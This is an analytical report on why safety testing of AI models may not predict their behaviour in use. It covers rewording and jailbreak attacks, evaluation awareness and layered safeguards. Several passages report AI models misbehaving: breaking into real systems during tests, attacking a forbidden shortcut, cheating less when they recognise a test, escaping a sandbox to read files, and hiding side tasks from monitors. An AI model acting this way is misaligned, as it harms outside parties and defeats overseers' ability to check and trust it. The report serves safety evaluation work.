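A developer who uses any of these methods to predict failures in use has to assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues found that small changes in wording can undermine this assumption. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance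 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the change, because some estimates will be too high by chance. But plain sampling confirmed that rewording had a real effect. With 100 answers sampled for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%. A tester who measured only one wording of each request would have learned little about how the model answers people who word the same request differently.

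Testing many wordings helps predict the risk from new requests. If a share F of tested requests has a risk no higher than some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F at 99%, for example, 100 new requests have a 63% chance of including one above the limit. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easy trial, though, because they divided the rewordings at random. Almost every original request would have had versions in both groups, so the predictions were mostly about new wordings of requests already tested.

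The best evidence on ordinary use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed identifying details, and had the next model write the reply at a randomly chosen point. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools, and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the results.

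The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", when the real rate was 35.2. The main cause of error was that the simulation did not reproduce the tools and other conditions of real use closely enough. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations, which should have removed any error caused by changes in users' requests, but most of the error remained. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

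So for ordinary users, past requests seem to be a good guide to future ones from one release to the next. But the forecasts were not clearly better than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. They were more useful where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The study left out business customers, programmers using the model through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, and the results might be different for any of these.

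It also does not detect very rare failures. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of traffic, or 30 cases a day at a million daily requests. The hospital could copy the method by replaying a year's 100,000 queries through each new version of its adviser. If the new version gave no harmful doses, the hospital could conclude only that the rate was below about 1 in 33,000, but the test would at least use real queries from nurses. A hospital installing its first adviser would have no such record, and nurses' queries would be a poor guide if the company opened the adviser to the public.

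Past traffic is a much weaker guide to deliberate misuse. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers. In the invented forecast above, the most dangerous of a million requests has a 1 in 18 chance of producing harm each time it is sent. An ordinary user would almost never send it, but an attacker who found it could send it 50 times and have a 94% chance of producing harm at least once.

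## The coverage argument and its premises

An ordinary user will almost never send the one request in a million that breaks a model, while an attacker may spend weeks looking for it. A developer who releases a model after a clean test often relies on an argument that ignores this difference. The test exercised the relevant situations, the argument goes, and the system behaved acceptably in them, so it will behave acceptably in use. The conclusion follows only if six other things are true:

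1. The testers' list of hazards is complete.
2. The test inputs resemble the inputs the system will receive in use.
3. A system that handles one input safely will handle similar inputs safely.
4. Nobody is searching for the inputs that the testers left out.
5. The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
6. The released system is the one that the testers examined.

### Four kinds of coverage

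Coverage is a fraction whose value depends on what the testers count. Suppose the medication adviser has information on 1,000 drugs, and the hospital has listed 20 hazards, such as overdoses and allergies. Each of the hospital's 5,000 test queries is about a different pair of drugs for one of 20 types of patient, grouped by age and kidney function.

| What the testers count | What the test exercised | Coverage |
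|---|---|---|
| Code | Nearly every line of the program that runs the model | Nearly 100% |
| Listed hazards | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Possible inputs | 5,000 of 9,990,000 combinations of two drugs and a patient type | 0.05% |
| Attacker strategies | None, because every query was an honest one | 0% |

The hospital could truthfully advertise either of the first two figures. But many patients take five drugs at once, and there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five drugs from 1,000, so even 0.05% overstates the test's coverage. A stricter measure of code coverage, such as aviation's modified condition/decision coverage, would not help because the adviser's medical judgement is not in the code.

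Researchers have tried to find a better equivalent for neural networks. One older approach counts how many of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) the tests activate. *RACC* (2026) rejects this approach for language models because it does not scale to their size and many neurons have nothing to do with safety. Its alternative is to find safety-related concepts in the model's internal activity and measure how thoroughly a set of attacks exercises them. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it depends on finding the right concepts.

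Coverage can also refer to what testers found rather than what they tried. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) measures it by how many categories of a safety policy an attacking program finds risks in. A high score can therefore result from a strong attacker or an unsafe model, and a perfectly safe model would score zero.

A full count of attack strategies can still mislead if testers use some far more than others. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in material that an AI agent reads), describes an earlier attack program with seven strategies, two of which supplied about 80% of the examples it learned from. The study recommends reporting coverage of attack techniques alongside the success rate, because a low success rate may only mean that the attacker kept using the same techniques.

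### Whether the list of hazards is complete

Testers cannot deliberately test for a danger nobody has thought of. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers and undermining government decisions. Anthropic argues this list is sufficient.

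Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document. He points out that the list concentrates on intentional harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and he considers most of the harm incidental to what the agents were trying to do. He also thinks that answers to the eight listed dangers are weak evidence about a ninth, because the company prepared them with those eight in mind.

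The list of hazards can omit testing itself. The UK AI Security Institute gives models open internet access and turns off some of their filters to see what they can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents had carried out sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

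Even a search of past records can start from an incomplete list. The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The scan covered everything on the company's list, but the list was missing a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

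A developer can reply that a safeguard may work against hazards nobody listed. The shop's assistant can only read order records and grant refunds of up to $50, so the shop can limit its refund losses without anticipating every conversation that might lead to a refund, though it still has to worry about what the assistant tells customers. The reply is much weaker for the public agent, which can run code and reach other people's computers. Open-ended testing may add hazards to the agent's list, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

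### Whether tests resemble use

Boeing's pilots coped with an unintended MCAS activation in the simulator, but without the other alarms that sounded on the accident flights. Tests of language models can differ from real use in less obvious ways.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity was based on shared words, with more weight on unusual ones, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings.

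| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts to one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts to real requests | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to one another as to real requests. Using both benchmarks does not solve the problem. By two other statistical measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real requests, and Kaur concludes that they cover a narrow range of hostile prompts and are partly redundant.

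This result is limited because the real requests came from ordinary use, and hostile prompts ought to look different. AdvBench could be far from everyday conversation and still close to what attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about whether it is, because no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. A low similarity score also does not prove that a model will fail in use, but it does mean that the developer needs a reason to think the test result applies to real use.

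Without such a reason, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose the adviser gives a harmful dose for every newborn and is otherwise perfect, and each test query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of concerning a newborn. The adviser has a 61% chance of passing all 5,000 queries, and the hospital would calculate that the adviser's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,670. That calculation is correct for the mix of patients in the test, but in a maternity ward where 30% of queries concern newborns, the failure rate would be 30%.

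Replaying real traffic, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT conversations, makes this premise mostly true for ordinary use. It helps less with agents that work for hours with other systems, because the agents' surroundings are hard to reproduce. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic added a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview but saw the most worrying behaviour only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long, networked tasks in a short time. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and monitoring, and less on testing beforehand. That seems right for agents, although gradual release exposes some people to the failures that the tests missed.

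### From one input to similar ones

Testers of ordinary software can often check one case and infer the rest. If a shop's code sends every refund request above $50 to the same rule, a test at $60 is good evidence about $70. A language model has no such rule to inspect, and Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer.

Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, in which a model refuses particular wordings, from structural safety, in which it avoids the underlying harm however someone asks. A clean benchmark result is evidence of structural safety only if the model also resists unfamiliar versions of the same requests. Developers who train a model on published test prompts make the result weaker evidence, because the model may learn the prompts themselves. For this reason, Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets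 secret.

Training a model against a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist prompt injections, then added machine-made attacks that clustered around two templates. After the addition, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A test using only the familiar attacks could have missed this increase.

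*AutoPI* cites jailbreak research in which training on a wider range of techniques improved resistance to unseen attacks, even when the amount of training data stayed the same. Google DeepMind accordingly rewards its automated attacker for finding fundamentally different techniques, not for rewording old ones.

Developers can also measure how far a passing result generalises. Suppose a developer has 12 families of attack and hides three of them from everyone who trains the model. If attacks from the nine known families succeed 2% of the time and those from the hidden families 3%, the developer has some reason to expect similar results from a thirteenth family. If attacks from the hidden families succeed 20% of the time, the 2% mostly reflects what the model has memorised. Three families are a small sample, and an inventive attacker may come up with something unlike all 12.

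### When an attacker chooses the input

For ordinary users, the risk is an average over everything they might send. An attacker is interested only in the worst input:

risk per ordinary request = Σ P(x) × h(x)

risk from an attacker who finds the worst input = max h(x)

Here P(x) is how often ordinary users send input x, and h(x) is the chance that x produces harm. Testing and repairing most inputs reduces the average chance of harm, but it reduces the maximum only if the worst input is among those repaired.

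Suppose users can make 10,000 kinds of request, all equally common, and 100 of them produce a harmful answer. Testers try 9,000 kinds at random, find the 90 that produce harmful answers, and fix them all.

| | Before testing | After testing 90% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful kinds of request | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an ordinary request causes harm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average tries needed by an attacker who searches at random | 99 | 909 |
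| Average tries needed by an attacker who skips what the testers tried | 99 | 91 |

The ordinary user is ten times safer. An attacker who knows nothing about the test needs about nine times as many tries to find a flaw. But an attacker who knows which requests were tested, perhaps because they came from a public benchmark, can search just the thousand untested ones. Flaws are as common among those as they were among all requests before the test, so 90% coverage gives no protection against this attacker. If the attacker publishes a request that works, other people can use it on their first try.

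Adaptive testing restores some of the argument because testers search for flaws and follow up on weaknesses as an attacker would, so their failure to find a flaw is evidence about how hard it is to find. The developer can then claim that attackers with similar skill, access and time would probably fail too, but has to give up the claim that some percentage of inputs is safe. The claim about attackers is more useful when the danger is misuse.

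The strength of this claim depends on how thorough the search was. *AutoPI* describes how OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, narrowed to a small class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defending model. OpenAI now requires that the attacker not settle on one style. Kaur notes that, with fixed prompts, the number of trials needed to find a failure rises in proportion to its rarity. Whether adaptive attackers can do fundamentally better is, according to Kaur, the most important open question about the limits of testing.

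An AI agent may also search for gaps in its own restrictions. If it cannot complete a task honestly, it may try one route after another until something works, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it attacked the forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's tests. Such an agent may find a gap that no ordinary user would stumble on. The hospital can reasonably assume that its nurses are not attacking the adviser, but if it lets the adviser act on its own, the adviser itself may look for gaps.

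### Whether a model behaves the same when tested

The coverage argument depends on the premise that a test is a sample of the system's behaviour. This premise fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

Models can recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models were also well above chance. On some benchmarks, three of the strongest models gave an average probability above 83% that they were reading a test.

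A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that the model thought it was being tested in about 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. A model's written output may not reveal this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

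A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and in some experiments it does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to seek reward by any means. This model, the one testers would most need to catch, cheated significantly less on impossible coding tasks when Anthropic presented them as a test for cheating. Presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference to the version without that training.

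Models can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A developer who dismisses alarming test behaviour because the model "knew it was a test" overlooks the possibility that the model might do the same thing when it wrongly believes it is being tested.

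According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in its August 2026 Risk Report that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessments, which test whether a model acts as intended. These assessments are one part of a broader argument that also draws on monitoring and experience with earlier models. Much of that argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. The evidence for this claim also comes largely from tests, in which the models did poorly when asked to reason without writing their reasoning down, disguise their actions or misbehave selectively. Anthropic concedes that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail.

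The report therefore puts considerable weight on test results, though Anthropic has become less sure of them. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, and attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic admitting that it is less confident in its assessment of an unreleased internal model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in what models can do.

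METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised doubts in its review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that if a model is dangerously misaligned, its awareness of tests would undermine them much more than such awareness does on average.

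A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose a good model passes an alignment assessment 95% of the time, and a bad model passes 10% of the time if it does not recognise the test and passes every time if it does.

| Chance that a bad model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | How far a pass lowers the odds that the model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5-fold |
| 26% | 33% | 2.8-fold |
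| 90% | 91% | 1.04-fold |

The result is still useful at 26% but almost worthless at 90%, and measuring awareness in a model that turns out to be harmless does not tell the developer which row applies. Repeating the test may not help either. Kaur argues that if the model follows one strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more than what the model shows under that strategy.

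More realistic tests may only partly prevent models from suspecting that they are being tested. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute collected records of its staff programming with Claude, to see whether models were reacting to an artificial environment or to the task itself. Developers can make an artificial environment more realistic, but they may be unable to disguise the task. Models probably do not yet do the most dangerous kinds of work in real life, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

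A model's record in use provides evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was less likely to defy instructions because earlier models had been in public use without consistently doing so. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors. Until there is better evidence, a developer can at least narrow its claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a narrower claim instead of a score. The developer of the public agent might state that the agent passed under conditions it could probably recognise as a test, and make no promise about other conditions.

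### Whether the tested system is the released one

A developer has most control over this premise, but it can still fail unexpectedly. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on the company's exchanges with contractors until April 2026. Test results for the protected system therefore did not apply to these 133 million exchanges.

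The model itself may also have changed since it was tested. Anthropic briefly reviews a new model before beginning wide internal use, and Mowshowitz notes that most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in training. He dislikes this but recognises that the alternatives have serious drawbacks. Waiting for the final version and testing it from scratch would delay every model, and developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release.

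A test can still be useful when the tested system differs from the released one. For example, testing a model with its filters off can give a cautious estimate of what the filtered version could do. The developer needs to know whether each difference makes the test overstate or understate the risk. Extra filters will usually reduce misuse, while a new tool may let the model do things that nobody tested.

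Routine engineering can catch many of these problems. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into reproducible tests, which a developer can run again whenever the system changes. The developer should also check the live product, for example by writing a harmless request that should trigger the classifiers and sending it through every route people use to reach the model. A daily check would have exposed the contractor gap almost immediately if it had included the contractors' route.

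### What more testing can repair

More testing is most useful for checking the premises about similar inputs and the released version. A developer can hold back families of attack, measure how the model handles them, and repeat the tests after every change. Once it has real traffic, it can also use that traffic to make the tests resemble ordinary use.

When the concern is an attacker, testing more prompts of the same kind adds little. The developer needs testers with varied skills who adapt their approach, and even then it can only support a claim about how much effort an attack would take. Further exploration will also add to the list of hazards, but it can never show that the list is complete.

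Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to address by testing, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Running many more tests that the model can recognise adds little, so the developer needs other evidence, such as the model's internal activity and its behaviour when monitored in real work.

The hospital can therefore make a fairly good coverage argument for an adviser that only answers nurses' questions. It knows what the adviser is for, can collect real queries and has little reason to expect attackers. The argument for the public agent relies most heavily on premises that testing does little to strengthen.

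## Deployments whose stakes exceed what testing can show

Even if all six premises of the coverage argument held for the public agent, its developer might not be able to run enough tests. Software engineers faced this problem around 1990, when airliners were switching to computerized controls. Nobody could test a program thoroughly enough to confirm that it met aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

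### A billion hours without a failure

The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a system that met the target would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

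P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

Testers who want 95% confidence set the probability of seeing no failures in t hours to 0.05. This gives t ≈ 3/λ, the rule of three, where λ is the failure rate per hour. If λ is one in a billion, t is 3 billion hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single system would have to run without a failure for about 342,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider a weaker requirement, an even chance that the system will run for another billion hours without failing. An assessor with no other evidence would still need to see a billion failure-free hours, or 114,000 years. In another of their examples, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours. That assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets that target before the test starts.

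In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how much running many copies at once shortens the wait. Their target was ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
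| 10,000 | 114 years |

The two NASA researchers thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. An AI developer can run far more, and a million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but they question whether anyone can fully trust the test set-up and the program that marks the answers. FAR.AI's automated graders, for instance, missed many successful attacks.

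Repairing faults as they appear does not overcome the limit, because the common faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times the expected wait after 130. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in six programs to the aviation target and found that reaching the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

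These systems may still have been safe. American telephone switches were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year, but engineers knew this from years of use in many places, and a developer has no such evidence before release.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers have 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

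Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes the task harder. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By the same formulas, showing that cars with 20% fewer deaths are safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles can provide some evidence about them, but a car with fewer minor crashes will not necessarily have fewer deadly ones.

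Developers have since argued for safety by combining several kinds of evidence, including simulation, supervised driving, gradual expansion to new cities and comparisons with human crash rates. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers by a researcher who reworked RAND's calculation, defends this general approach. The researcher argues that nobody would develop such a car without many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the developer's existing confidence. Judged this way, the same miles support a stronger safety claim, provided that the earlier confidence was justified. The researcher still values simple calculations like RAND's, because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

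### The largest tolerable failure rate

A developer can turn the residual risk formula around to find the failure rate it has to demonstrate:

p_max = R_max / (N × H)

R_max is the expected harm per year that society will accept. Suppose a regulator sets it at $1 million for the public agent, 50 times the $20,000 in the earlier example, and 1,000 people a year seriously attempt misuse. Each test campaign takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, roughly the rate OpenAI paid testers of GPT-4.

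| Harm from one success | Accepted frequency | Largest tolerable p per attempt | Clean campaigns needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $12 billion |
| $10 billion | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $120 billion |
| $1 trillion | Once in 1 million years | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $12 trillion |

The top row is close to OpenAI's threshold for systemic risk. According to *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company defines this risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident.

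A budget of $40 million, at least 200 times the fees for GPT-4, would buy 10,000 campaigns. If none of them found a failure, the upper bound would be about 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times too high for the top row and 300,000 times too high for the bottom row. Given AISI's record, at least one campaign would probably find a failure.

The developer can fairly object that a jailbreak does not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. If only one in 10,000 people with a working jailbreak could do $10 billion of damage, the safeguards could fail once in 1,000 attempts and still meet the target in the middle row. About 3,000 clean campaigns, costing $12 million, could support that failure rate. But red teaming cannot measure the 1 in 10,000 figure, so specialists have to estimate it, as in the misuse safety case. If their estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the calculated risk will be wrong by the same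 factor.

### Shared flaws and published weights

The table treats every failure as a separate event, but AI failures often come in groups. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same medication adviser, and each hospital's copy has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns were independent, a hospital somewhere would lose its adviser about every 100 days and could borrow help from a neighbour. If a single fault stopped every copy, all 10,000 hospitals would lose their advisers together about once in 2,700 years. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, but in the second no neighbour would have a working adviser.

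Reusable jailbreaks are worse because they raise the average too. Suppose that in the middle row of the table the jailbreak is the only obstacle, so anyone who copies it succeeds. If the developer patches it within a week, about 19 more attackers get through first, and the tolerable chance of finding it falls from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 200 million. If it works for the rest of the year, an average of 500 attackers get through, and the tolerable chance is 1 in 5 billion.

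A company that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to patch the copies people download. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse: classifiers that check traffic in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Nearly all of these depend on Anthropic running the model itself, so someone who has downloaded a model can run it without them.

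Red teaming the safeguards of a model whose weights will be published reveals little about the risk, because other people can remove its refusals, train it further and later connect it to tools that do not exist yet. The developer has to find out what the model could do after those changes, but testers can only try the methods known at the time. Anthropic tested an early version of its model without refusals. Biology experts gave the help they received a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it the top score. The company judges that the finished model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Publishing the weights of such a model would make that help permanently available to everyone.

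Testing can still be enough for a weaker model that, even without refusals, gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Publishing a model also lets outside researchers examine it and lets a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company.

### What other evidence can add

Defenders of a release can reply that nobody meant to rely on tests alone. A safety case combines test results with evidence about the design, the developer's methods, independent layers of defence and experience in use. Aircraft makers have always worked this way, and airliners are very safe.

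Littlewood and Strigini found that each of these kinds of evidence has its own limit. A developer's record is one example. Under the uniform prior, an AI company that has released ten models without a catastrophe has an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again, which leaves an 8% chance that the next model does not meet the standard. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each model can do things its predecessors could not.

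Combining evidence helps most when the pieces do not share an assumption. Suppose three separate lines of evidence each cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of ten. If the odds start even, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.1%. But suppose all three assume that the model is not hiding its abilities, and there is a 5% chance that this is false. If a dangerous model would then appear safe on all three, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 5%, and a fourth line of evidence with the same weakness would hardly change it.

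In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Aviation itself is an awkward model. Littlewood and Strigini complained that its software standard accompanied a very low failure target but accepted evidence that could not show the target had been met. Some engineers argued instead that aviation was right to certify software without a numerical failure rate, since nobody could produce one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that choosing between two sets of practices already requires judging which will lead to fewer accidents.

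### Layers that fail together

Most safety cases for AI rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth", with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Layers are attractive because if three of them each miss 1 attack in 100, and their misses are independent, only 1 attack in a million gets through.

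Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning in software where three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each program runs once a second and fails independently once in a million runs, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about 1 in 90 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They cite a well-known experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone.

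The hard inputs for AI safeguards come from skilled attackers. Suppose 1% of attempts are skilled, and each layer misses half of those but only 1 in 100 of all attempts.

| | Share of attempts that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| If every attempt is equally hard to stop | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| If 1% of attempts are skilled | 1 in 800 |

A developer that measured each layer separately would see the same 99% in both rows. It has to attack all the layers together, and that takes as many campaigns as if there were only one layer.

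The way the layers are connected also affects how many attacks they catch. In Fable 5.1, a fast probe screens all traffic for hacking, and a slower classifier examines only what the probe has flagged. This saves computation and reduces false alarms, but an attacker only has to fool one of the two. If each catches 99% of the attacks it sees, together they catch about 98%, less than either would alone.

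Multiplication is sound for one special design, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Channel A does the whole job and is too complicated to be perfect. Channel B does only the critical part and is simple enough that it may have no flaws at all. The system fails only if both do, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a flaw)

Whether B has a flaw does not depend on what A does with a particular request. If A fails once in 1,000 requests and engineers put the chance that B has any flaw at 1%, the chance that both fail on a request is at most 1 in 100,000. The hospital could treat its adviser as channel A and a table of maximum doses as channel B. The public agent has no obvious channel B, because nobody could seriously argue that a classifier for dangerous text might be perfect.

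### Proof

Only a proof could show that a simple channel is flawless, and proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

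A fuzzer tries only some inputs, while a proof covers every input within its limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. The proofs show that programs started from 239 entry points finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on a modelled chip and operating system.

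They concern ordinary code, for which engineers can define "no memory error" exactly, but engineers cannot define "no help with a weapon" that exactly for a model. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that the real surroundings may differ from that description. In 1993 they knew of no software for which proof gave practically complete assurance.

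Developers can still use proof to strengthen the container around a model. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in a sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Developers could now try to prove that the code of a sandbox, or of the check that limits a refund, has no flaw of that kind. The proof will not help if somebody gives the model a password to a system outside the container.

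### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer admits a few users, watches what happens and then admits more. The formula Littlewood and Strigini used for failure-free hours can also be applied to tasks. Judged on its record alone, a model that has completed 1,000 tasks without a serious failure has about a 1 in a million chance of reaching a billion without one, however many stages the developer uses. Stages limit how many people are using the model when it first fails, and they leave the developer able to withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two hosted models in June 2026, but they do little to prevent that failure. The hospital could reasonably accept that, but it isn't enough if the first failure is a catastrophe.

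Like rapid patching, monitoring limits how often a failure repeats but helps little against fast attacks. Monitoring may also get harder. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Lowering the stakes

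A developer that cannot test enough for a deployment's stakes can lower the stakes until feasible testing is enough. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights, show how this can work. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against an old version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. At release, these were life scientists, with security specialists to follow.

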